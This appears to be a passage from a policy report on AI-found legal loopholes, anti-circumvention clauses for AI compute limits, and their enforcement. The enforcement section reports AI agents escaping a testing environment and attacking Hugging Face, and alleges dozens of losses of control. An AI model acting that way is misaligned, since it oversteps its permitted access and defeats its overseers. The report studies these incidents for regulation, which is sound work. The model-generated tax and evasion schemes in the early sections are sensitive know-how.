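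The patches reduced the value of loopholes. In most of the five systems, the highest score came early and later plans scored lower. In the final round, no plan passed the study's checks in four of the five, although a single round is too few attempts to show that the search had ended. Reducing a loophole's value would help a tax authority more than an AI ban, since a developer could still use an awkward and expensive loophole to build the forbidden system.

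Liu and colleagues also tested which loopholes lasted longest. They pooled the plans from different methods, closed the most common remaining loophole in each of five rounds, and had Gemini judge which plans still worked. Plans from reinforcement learning survived much longer than plans made by combining and altering earlier ones. Many of those altered plans looked different from one another but failed together as more loopholes were closed.

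### What the simulation leaves out

Gemini simulated the consequences of each plan, wrote the patches and judged whether a plan matched a known loophole. Liu and colleagues checked some of this work against human judgement. Gemini agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 possible matches, although the two people involved in the initial labelling agreed with each other on only 83. In a separate check, annotators accepted 89.8% of Gemini's judgements about which actions a plan involved. They did not check the consequences and scores that Gemini then calculated.

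Qwen might also have learned to write plans that Gemini scores highly instead of finding real gaps in the rules. To test this, Liu and colleagues had Qwen predict which of two plans would score higher, and it was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing. This is some reassurance, but training can give a model a habit that it cannot describe.

The matching could be generous. Gemini matched one airline plan to nine of the ten later changes to the airline rules. Under that plan, travellers would book a cheap connecting flight through the city they wanted, leave at the connection, carry only hand luggage, and keep their frequent flyer accounts off such bookings. Leaving off the accounts is meant to keep the airline from noticing, so part of what the study counts as a loophole is closer to evasion than avoidance.

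The airline trick is also well known among travellers, and Qwen may have picked it up from its training data. The drug patent results raise the same doubt. The first patch in that run stopped brand-name manufacturers from delaying a cheaper competitor with repeated 30-month stays, as Congress did in 2003. Later patches limited payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the U.S. Supreme Court opened to challenge in 2013. The patches after those covered reforms that Congress has debated but not passed. Liu and colleagues present this as rediscovery in historical order, but a model trained on years of commentary about drug patents could reproduce the same sequence from that commentary.

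Qwen cannot have relied only on memory, because it found about half or more of the planted loopholes in imaginary worlds. But training gave it no advantage in those worlds, and simply writing 60 plans worked better than training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the design of the imaginary systems, which concentrate on a planted flaw and leave little to find once it is discovered. A better test would use regulations whose loopholes were discovered only after the model's training data ends.

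The simulation also had no court. A plan succeeded if it complied with the rules and patches as written, so Mrs Gregory's six-day company would have succeeded, although judges ruled against her based on the statute's purpose. A simulated court might fill this gap. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident, which 61 U.S. federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. Some versions required a fixed rule and others a standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases.

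However, precedent had already settled what the standard required in that dispute, whereas a court facing a new avoidance scheme has to work out the law's purpose for itself. Posner and Saran also note that judges may depart from the formal law in pursuit of justice, so a model that always follows it could be poor at predicting how they would treat a clever scheme.

### Reviewing a law before it passes

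Lawmakers could use the same kind of search to repair a bill before companies see it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University proposed a system for doing this with tax law, called Shelter Check. It would read proposed tax changes and warn drafters about unintended consequences, according to Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters* (2023).

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested how well models could find tax schemes. They reconstructed 36 known American schemes, and each reconstruction took an expert at least nine hours. They gave two models the relevant law and a taxpayer's situation and goal, and asked for a scheme. A tax expert gave the top grade to 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview and seven of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The low scores suggest that the models had not memorised the schemes.

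One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. Suppose a taxpayer owns 80% of an investment fund that makes two opposite bets, one losing 100 and the other gaining 100. The fund closes the losing bet first, and the taxpayer claims a loss of 80. Other investors then add enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 20% before the fund closes the winning bet. The taxpayer reports a gain of only 20, leaving a net tax loss of 60 even though the bets cancelled out.

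The expert judged that this scheme worked under the legal texts supplied. But TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) quotes the team's view that the scheme is "probably a loser in court" and likely to require disclosure. Like Ramsay's two loans, it depends on a court looking at a loss without the matching gain. A search based only on the text will therefore find some loopholes that a court would close.

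Models were also poor at rejecting bad schemes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known scheme so that the scheme could not work, and Claude 4 still rated 20 of the 36 at least arguable. When models graded newly generated schemes, their grades agreed poorly with the expert's. A drafting office would need lawyers to check the results, and many American tax specialists charge more than $1,000 an hour. Such review may be affordable for one short AI statute, but not for a whole tax code.

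Another approach is to translate the law into computer code. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype in which simulated taxpayers try the options the coded rules allow. Unusually profitable sequences of choices point to possible schemes. The translation is expensive, so covering a large body of law this way would be difficult.

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, looked for flaws that could disable a law or an institution. They define a legal zero-day as a newly discovered flaw that causes serious disruption at once, without a court case, and takes weeks or months to repair. In 2017, for example, some Australian politicians discovered that they held a second nationality, which the constitution had prohibited for members of parliament since 1901. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the disruption lasted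 about 18 months. An AI regulator could face a similar problem if a developer discovered that the regulator's officials had never been validly appointed.

Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to put subtle flaws into existing laws, for instance by narrowing a definition so that a prohibition no longer covered the conduct it was meant to stop. They then told six models to review the altered laws as if for Australia's parliamentary drafting office. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the flaw in 10% of attempts, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, reports that no model solved four of the nine puzzles. But each puzzle had only one accepted answer, so a model that found a different real flaw received no credit. The models also could not search the internet.

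These figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and current models are much stronger. In *AIs Hacking the Law* (November 2026), Schneier quoted researchers who had used language models to find "a substantial number" of apparently unrecorded flaws in German law. They published only those they thought nobody could use to cause serious harm. They noted that courts block most exploits through interpretation, so it is unclear how many of the flaws would hold up in court.

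Governments have begun to use AI for drafting, with mixed results. The TUM Legal Tech Group at the Technical University of Munich is working on AI-supported drafting of German tax law. In the US Congress, lawyers who turn proposals into bills spend longer correcting AI-generated drafts than they would need to write their own, according to Politico reporting relayed in *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel* (Staunstrup, 2026). Using a model to write a bill can add mistakes, whereas the purpose of a separate review is to find them.

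### Who gains more?

Lawmakers have several advantages if they choose to use them. They decide what a company must prove and who hears disputes. They can require a licence before training, which leaves a developer less room for workarounds than a list of forbidden acts. They can also spend months testing a draft in private, and a government could secure early access to a model not yet available to most companies.

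Companies can adopt new tools without waiting for a legislature or a public procurement process. Because the law is public and their plans are private, they can search for a loophole that fits a particular project. If a bill takes several months to come into force, they can examine it with newer models than its drafters used. Frontier developers have a further advantage because they build those models and can use them first, unless the law gives officials access.

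Lawmakers also have to close every loophole, because a company needs only one. Suppose a bill contains ten loopholes and a developer's model has a 60% chance of finding each one. The table shows how likely the developer is to find at least one that works, assuming the two sides' searches and the courts' decisions are independent.

| Lawmakers' defence | Chance that the developer finds a working loophole |
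|---|---|
| A review that finds 60% of loopholes | 94% |
| A review that finds 95% | 26% |
| A review that finds 60%, and courts that defeat nine in ten of the rest | 22% |
| A review that finds 95%, and courts that defeat nine in ten of the rest | 3% |

Lawmakers therefore need more than a model as good as the developer's if the two models find different loopholes. If both found exactly the same ones, the review would leave the developer none to use. In this example, a purpose-based standard behind the detailed rules helps about as much as a far better review, and it also covers loopholes that no model has found.

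Courts can provide that protection only if they have time to hear the cases. *AI-Generated Legal Advice Overwhelms Bavarian Social Courts* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that people using AI for legal advice have filed so many weak claims that the courts face significant delays. A developer with a weak argument could benefit from similar delays if it were allowed to continue training until the court ruled.

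An experiment could measure which side gains more. One team would use a model to repair a draft AI law, and a second team would search the repaired text for loopholes with a model of the same age or a newer one. Experienced judges, not told which model produced each scheme, would decide which schemes defeated the law's purpose and which of those they could stop. If the second team's success rose sharply with a model only six months newer, early access to new models would matter more to lawmakers than extra drafting time.

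Records from real regulation would show whether the same happens outside an experiment. Officials could track how long after a rule's publication the first product designed around it appears, and how long they then take to respond. If AI shortened only the first interval, companies would be gaining an advantage, unless courts were also rejecting a larger share of the new schemes before anyone could profit from them.

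## How could an anti-circumvention clause for AI be worded?

An anti-circumvention clause for AI could require regulators to add linked training runs together and to count computation that a developer gained by using someone else's model, without covering genuinely smaller models. Legislators could take most of the wording from existing laws on digital platforms, mergers and exports. Punishment is a harder problem than in tax law, where an authority that defeats a scheme collects the tax, because someone who breaks an AI ban may go to prison and criminal law requires fair warning.

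### Clauses in force outside tax

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts special duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. A company normally becomes one if, among other things, its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" a service to get around these thresholds (wording reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*). The European Commission may demand information as soon as it suspects a split, and may designate the company as a gatekeeper anyway. A later paragraph of the article forbids gatekeepers to undermine their duties by any means, so the Commission can also rely on the effect of their conduct.

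American law requires large mergers to be reported in advance. Rule 801.90, quoted in HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026), requires officials to disregard any device used "for the purpose of avoiding" this duty and to apply the law to the substance of the deal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* uses almost the same words for foreign investment and gives the example of a foreign company that gives an American citizen money to buy a business on its behalf.

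In 2016 Toshiba wanted to sell its medical equipment business to Canon before its financial year ended on 31 March, which left no time for merger clearance. Toshiba sold all the voting shares to a company created for the deal for $900. Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options on the voting shares, and exercised the options in December, after clearance. Formally, nobody had made a reportable purchase in March, but Federal Trade Commission staff pointed out that Toshiba already had its money and that the new company would give up its shares for a fixed fee however well the business did. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million.

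Toshiba needed the money to avoid bankruptcy, but FTC staff did not accept a legitimate motive as a defence. They ask whether the benefit the parties wanted came from avoiding or delaying the filing. If so, they disregard the structure and check whether the underlying deal was reportable. A purchase just below the size limit therefore stays lawful even if the buyer chose the amount to escape review, because it is not part of a larger deal.

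Judging a deal by its substance helps only if the law covers that substance. The law firm HSF Kramer argues that Rule 801.90 does not normally apply to deals like Nvidia's with the chip start-up Groq. Merger rules do not treat hiring staff or taking a non-exclusive licence as an acquisition, so officials would still find nothing reportable. The firm makes an exception for a licence that is exclusive in practice, for instance because the start-up dissolves after granting it.

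The export rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) forbid any transaction or other action "with intent to evade" them. The penalties can be civil or criminal, according to BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*. Torres Trade Law's *EAR Enforcement Actions in 2021* describes one charge labelled "evasion", against VTA Telecom, the Californian subsidiary of a Vietnamese state-owned company. Officials based that charge on a neighbouring provision about knowingly taking part in a violation, rather than on the "intent to evade" provision. VTA settled six alleged violations for $1,869,372.

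A ban on intentional evasion does little against a product that stays within the limits. After Nvidia designed the A800 to comply with the 2022 chip rule, the US government rewrote the rule instead of charging the company with evasion.

| Clause | What officials must show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act, Article 13, on splitting a service | Purpose of circumventing the thresholds | Designation as a gatekeeper despite the split |
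| US merger rule 801.90 | Purpose of avoiding notification, and a deal that is reportable in substance | Officials disregard the structure, and the companies may owe civil penalties |
| US export rule 764.2(h) | Intent to evade | Civil or criminal penalties |

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper in September 2023. Apple objected that its App Stores for different devices were separate services, so each would have to be measured against the Digital Markets Act's thresholds on its own. The EU's General Court rejected this argument on 8 July 2026 because all versions have the same purpose of connecting developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The court did not have to find that Apple had divided the App Store to escape the law. An AI statute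 could similarly treat training stages as one run because they contribute to the same model, whatever the developer's reasons for separating them.

The dispute over Apple's fees took longer. The Act required Apple to let developers distribute apps outside its store and tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes how Apple added new terms each time it opened its system:

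- In January 2024 it allowed rival app stores, but introduced a fee of €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. As announced, this would have cost an app with three million such installations €1 million a year, however little it sold.
- In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could direct customers to other offers. Apple relaxed the restrictions but added an "initial acquisition fee" and tiered charges for store services.
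- In August 2026 it replaced the installation fee with a 5% commission on digital sales in apps distributed outside its store, and dropped the two newer fees. An app with €200,000 of such sales would owe €10,000.

Apple (2026) says that the latest terms, which take effect on 1 October, resolve its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and distribution. It also says that its commissions reflect the value it creates for developers. The Commission welcomed the change and promised to monitor it. Alex Moore of Open Web Advocacy, a campaign group, told Xinhua that the 5% commission still gives Apple a major advantage over its competitors. Apple has challenged the fine in court.

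The Commission relied on the Act's specific duties in these proceedings and did not need the ban on splitting. Its 2025 order had its own anti-circumvention clause. According to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), Apple had to end the infringement and avoid conduct with "an equivalent object or effect". Even so, Apple and the Commission took almost 16 months to reach the August terms. The broad wording let the Commission object to replacement fees, but officials still had to examine each one.

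### Anti-evasion wording in AI bills

AI legislation mostly uses definitions to deal with avoidance. The June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification" by the same developer. But it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights, so a developer could argue that another round of pre-training doesn't count. The draft also doesn't count training by a different company.

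A broader provision in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliates had both purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and created a structure that would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages.

Sanders and Casar propose the harshest wording, which would penalise anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" their ban on superintelligence or their pause. Courts usually assume that each word in a statute adds something, so "circumvent" would probably cover conduct that does not violate the ban itself. Such conduct would carry the same penalties as an open breach, but the sponsors' summary gives no test for recognising it.

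### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any bill. The limit of 10^26 operations stands for whatever number legislators choose.

| Part | Illustrative wording | Model for this part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Object | The object of this Act is to prevent anyone from building a model that gives substantial help with making weapons of mass destruction. | The statement of purpose in Article 1 of the Digital Markets Act |
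| 2. Number | Nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations. | The threshold in California's SB 53, changed from a trigger into a ban |
| 3. Linked steps | The count includes every stage of the model's training by the developer, its affiliates and anyone working with them under an arrangement. It also includes the training of any model they started from. | Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, SB 53's definition of affiliates and the EU's cumulative count |
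| 4. Avoidance | If a main purpose or the effect of an arrangement is to give a model the abilities described in part 1 while leaving out of the count the computation that produced them, the regulator shall disregard the form of the arrangement and count that computation. | US merger rule 801.90, Canada's "main purposes" test and the Commission's order to Apple |
| 5. Safe harbour | A run below the limit is lawful, whatever the developer's motive, if it starts from no other model and uses other models' outputs only where they happen to occur in public data. | FTC staff's treatment of deals below the size limit, and the EU's exclusion of public data |
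| 6. Advance rulings | A developer may ask whether a planned run complies. The regulator shall answer within 60 days, and the answer binds the regulator if the developer disclosed all relevant facts. | The Commission's specification decisions, and tax rulings in Canada and Australia |
| 7. Updating | The regulator shall review the number every six months and lower it if smaller runs produce the abilities described in part 1. | Erben and colleagues' proposal for reviews twice a year, and the yearly adjustment of US merger thresholds |

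Officials applying the merger rule, Rule 801.90, look for a reportable deal beneath the structure, but a distilled model has no larger training run of its own to find. Part 4 therefore departs from that rule by requiring the regulator to count the computation behind the borrowed abilities. The regulator can rely on the word "effect" without proving what the developer intended, or on the word "purpose" to act before the model is finished.

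The safe harbour is narrow because companies arrange their affairs to qualify for broad exemptions. For example, a special dividend takes money out of a company before its sale and can bring the price below the reporting limit. In 2003 FTC staff advised that these dividends could never count as avoidance devices. Staff later withdrew the advice, so companies could no longer assume that every such dividend was safe. Writing conditions into the exemption from the start makes such a reversal less likely.

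Advance rulings can be quick enough to be useful. In September 2024 the European Commission opened two proceedings to specify how Apple should make its devices work with other companies' products, and it issued binding decisions six months later. This procedure is for guidance and does not lead to fines. But a ruling may not end a dispute, since Apple challenged both decisions in court. An AI developer should have to wait for the ruling before training, because a regulator cannot undo a training run afterwards.

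### Four schemes

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations in March and another 6 × 10^25 in September, and calls the second stage a new project. Part 3 counts both stages, so the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the limit, and the regulator does not need to find a motive. The FTC took a similar position in 2025, when it warned the drug company Novo Nordisk against "disaggregating an acquisition into multiple steps" and filing only at the end. The developer can lawfully proceed in stages if it finishes the first, asks for a ruling and trains no further until it has an answer. HSF Kramer thinks a buyer may similarly purchase shares up to the merger limit and wait for clearance before buying the rest.

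A second developer trains a model with only 2 × 10^25 operations, but buys its training data from a foreign company whose own model took 3 × 10^26. Part 3 does not cover this, because the foreign company is not an affiliate and its earlier run was not a stage in training the new model. Under part 4, the regulator tests the new model for weapons knowledge. If the purchased outputs gave the model that knowledge, the regulator adds the foreign company's computation, for a total of 3.2 × 10^26. If the model can only answer customer complaints and nobody planned for it to do more, the purchase is lawful. Part 4 is therefore narrower than Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to cover every model trained on a covered model's outputs, but the regulator has more to prove. To show where an ability came from, officials might have to compare the model with a similar one trained without the purchased data.

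The third developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and transfers it, with the staff, to a new company owned by outside investors. The new company trains the model with another 6 × 10^25 operations and licenses the result back to the developer. The new company has broken the limit, because part 3 also counts the operations used to train the model it started from. Whether the original developer is also responsible depends on whether the two were working together.

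American officials faced the same question in the late 1980s, when investors wanted to buy shares in a company without alerting it through a merger filing. An investment bank bought some of the shares under an agreement that it could later sell them to the investor or the investor could demand them. The government treated the bank as the investor's agent, and one of the investors, Donald Trump, agreed to pay $750,000. HSF Kramer lists signs of such an arrangement, including full payment before the filing, a planned later change of ownership, and a buyer that takes on the risk of loss or prospect of gain before filing. If the AI developer had sold its model outright and the buyer had independently decided to train it further, only the buyer would be liable.

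The last developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations on text written by people, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The developer falls within the safe harbour and passes, even if its lawyers wrote a memo welcoming the result. FTC staff reached a similar conclusion about a company buying a subsidiary for about $5 million in cash and $25 million in services. The parties clearly knew that their structure avoided a filing, but the deal was not reportable in substance. Meta also made a real change when it removed business users from Marketplace. The service left the Digital Markets Act's list of regulated services after the Commission accepted in April 2025 that it had fewer than 10,000 business users.

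The safe harbour would still protect this developer's small model if a better algorithm gave it dangerous abilities, and lowering the number under part 7 would affect only later runs. The same is true if customers obtain those abilities by letting the model work on a question for hours. To cover these cases, legislators would need a separate ban based on what a model can do, enforced through independent tests.

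### Prison and fair warning

The strongest objection to the clause concerns part 4. Suppose prosecutors charge the engineers who trained the model on purchased outputs. The engineers used 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. They could argue that they could not have known that another company's computation counted toward the limit until the regulator said so.

American courts take this kind of argument seriously. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for transporting a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The statute covered cars, lorries, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails, but the Court held that ordinary readers would take "vehicle" to mean something that moves on land. The justices accepted that Congress might well have used broader words if it had thought of aircraft, but they would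 not uphold the conviction on that basis. The argument from a statute's purpose that failed in this case succeeded a few years later against Mrs Gregory's tax scheme.

The merger rule is not precise either, even after decades of use. HSF Kramer calls the line between legitimate structuring and avoidance "necessarily imprecise" and notes that officials have enforced the rule only sporadically, in cases that seemed clear. Companies can tolerate that uncertainty when the usual result is a settlement, but engineers facing up to 20 years in prison could not reasonably be expected to accept it.

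Legislators could answer much of the objection by attaching only civil consequences to part 4. The regulator could stop a training run or order the developer to delete a model, which corresponds to cancelling a tax benefit. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, the U.S. Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil penalties. It also considered whether a business can ask officials what a law means and whether the law punishes only people who act knowingly. But calling a penalty civil may not be enough if it is severe, and dissolving a company for "circumventing" a ban would raise the same objection as a prison sentence.

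Prison would then be reserved for clear breaches, which could include knowingly exceeding the limit with computation by the developer and its affiliates, falsifying records, or continuing after an order to stop. The American export statute similarly reserves prison for wilful violations. The criminal offence should not extend to all of part 3 because, as in the spin-off example, people can disagree in good faith about whether two independent companies were working together.

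The regulator could also publish each decision under part 4 and treat any later use of the same scheme as a criminal breach. The first developer to use a scheme would lose its model, but nobody would go to prison, and later users would have fair warning. But the first model may already do the damage, and deleting the original achieves little once other people have copies.

A duty to ask in advance would reduce that risk. Legislators could require a ruling before any training run above 10^25 operations that starts from another company's model or deliberately uses another model's outputs. Training without a ruling would be an offence that depends on a few facts the developer knows before it starts. Few developers would be affected, since one count found just over 30 models above that level in May 2026. The engineers with the purchased data would have had to apply, and they could hardly have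 claimed a lack of warning if they had trained the model without an answer.

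## How are such rules enforced against well-resourced companies?

Regulators enforced a purpose-based ban against Volkswagen, one of the world's largest companies, but only after the offending cars had been on sale for about six years and outside researchers had noticed a problem. Enforcement of AI law has barely begun. By December 2026, European officials had demanded information from developers and California had sued OpenAI, but there was no public record of a fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose models or a penalty under SB 53.

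### Volkswagen's defeat device

Carmakers must pass a laboratory emissions test before they can sell a model. The test follows a fixed pattern, so a manufacturer could tune a car to pass it and still pollute on the road. American and European law therefore ban "defeat devices". The EU's 2007 regulation defines one as any element of design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature in order to alter the emission controls in a way that makes them less effective in normal use. The definition names no particular technology, so a manufacturer cannot escape it by inventing a new one.

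From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that monitored steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched a laboratory test, in which the wheels turn but nobody steers, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

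The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on real roads with portable equipment. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that did not fix the problem. In September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesels, the company admitted that it had designed the cars' software to cheat on emissions tests.

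About 11 million cars worldwide contained Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on American owners and environmental programmes, then pleaded guilty and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. Its total costs exceeded €30 billion. American courts sent two employees to prison, one for seven years.

European courts spent longer on the exceptions. EU law allows a defeat device that is necessary to protect the engine from damage and keep the car safe. Manufacturers used this exception to defend software that weakened emissions controls in cold or hot weather. Volkswagen's update to remove its original software included such a feature, so the controls worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius.

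In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice limited the exception to sudden and exceptional damage, excluding ordinary wear. Two years later it ruled that a device active for most of the year in normal driving could never qualify, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban. Any exemption for safety research in an AI ban would need a similar limit.

### AI enforcement up to December 2026

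The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests a week later and says they went to more than 30 companies.

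The first test of these powers came almost at once. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Yicai.

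On 11 September a Commission spokesman said officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). There is no public record of the Commission doing so. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage for such a model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

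OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cybersecurity risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had not shown this ability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, adds that the company called its wording "ambiguous" and had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public finding has followed.

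California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so the state could still use SB 53. But SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. It has a separate category for models that deceive their developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. An attack on a website may not fit either category.

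Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI said that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

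Other states have also relied on general law. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of deceptive practices in marketing ChatGPT. Such laws can cover conduct that an AI statute omits, but a court must then decide what safeguards the developer should have had.

### What a developer gains from delay

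Safety work takes time that a developer could spend selling its product. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

A regulator cannot recover a head start the way a tax authority recovers unpaid tax, so unless the company must surrender its profits, the penalty alone must deter it. Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion would earn $10 million a day in profit from a new model. Skipping a month of required safety work would gain it $300 million. If it has a 30% chance of being caught and penalized, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to make skipping the work unprofitable on average.

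The table applies the same assumptions to actual maximum fines and to the penalties in the California suit. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. It also reports that the agents took about 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face, but the court would have to decide what counts as one violation.

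| Penalty | Amount | Head start that it cancels at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 43 minutes |
| California suit, if each of 80 incidents counts | $400,000 | 17 minutes |
| California suit, if each of 17,600 actions counts | $88 million | 2.6 days |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 18 days |
| EU banned practices, 7% of turnover | $1.4 billion | 42 days |

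Daily fines grow the longer a company delays, but they can still be too small. Mills describes a US Senate bill with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Even if the developer in the example were certain to lose, it would need to commit 40 violations at once for the fine to match its daily profit.

A better way to match the penalty to the gain is to confiscate the gain, as German prosecutors did with Volkswagen in 2018. They ordered the company to pay €1 billion, made up of a €5 million fine, the legal maximum, and the €995 million economic benefit they attributed to the offence. California is also asking a court to make OpenAI surrender gains.

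An order to withdraw a model can cost the developer more than any fine in the table. If the developer saw a 30% chance of losing 100 days of sales, its expected loss would equal the $300 million it gained from a month's head start. But a regulator must be willing to give such an order, and customers who depend on the model will oppose it.

### What the regulator must know

Public summaries are unlikely to contain the data contracts and computing records that officials need to detect avoidance. California already requires developers to publish information about their training data, but LawAI, a legal research group, describes the statements from OpenAI and Anthropic as high-level and general. xAI sued to block the law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The American Bazaar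 reports that a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Giving detailed records to a regulator in confidence would address much of the trade secret objection.

Regulators also need to know how developers use models internally. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, so a rule requiring it to report known incidents would not have produced an earlier warning. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on monitoring by other AI systems, or on instructions to the models, when testing models.

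SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of the largest developers' safety plans, but Terms.Law (2026) notes that this requirement starts only in 2028.

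It is hard to establish afterwards why a company designed a product as it did. In 2014, American officials had on-road emissions measurements but could not easily tell whether a fault or a deliberate choice explained them. When a developer decides to end a training run, split it or move it to another company, it should therefore have to record its reasons at the time. Falsifying that record would be a separate offence, and easier to prove than a hidden purpose.

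### Disclosure, insiders and advisers

American emissions law requires manufacturers to list and justify every device that alters a car's emission controls when they apply for approval. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Fiat Chrysler of leaving at least eight pieces of software off its applications for about 104,000 vehicles. The company settled in 2019 for about $800 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Britain's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules let officials act against schemes before a court has judged them. A similar rule for AI could require developers to report any training run that ends within, say, 20% of a limit, and any model trained on a stronger model's outputs.

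Insiders can reveal what a company doesn't disclose. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare but 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and American law gives people who expose false bills a share of the money recovered. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage people to come forward.

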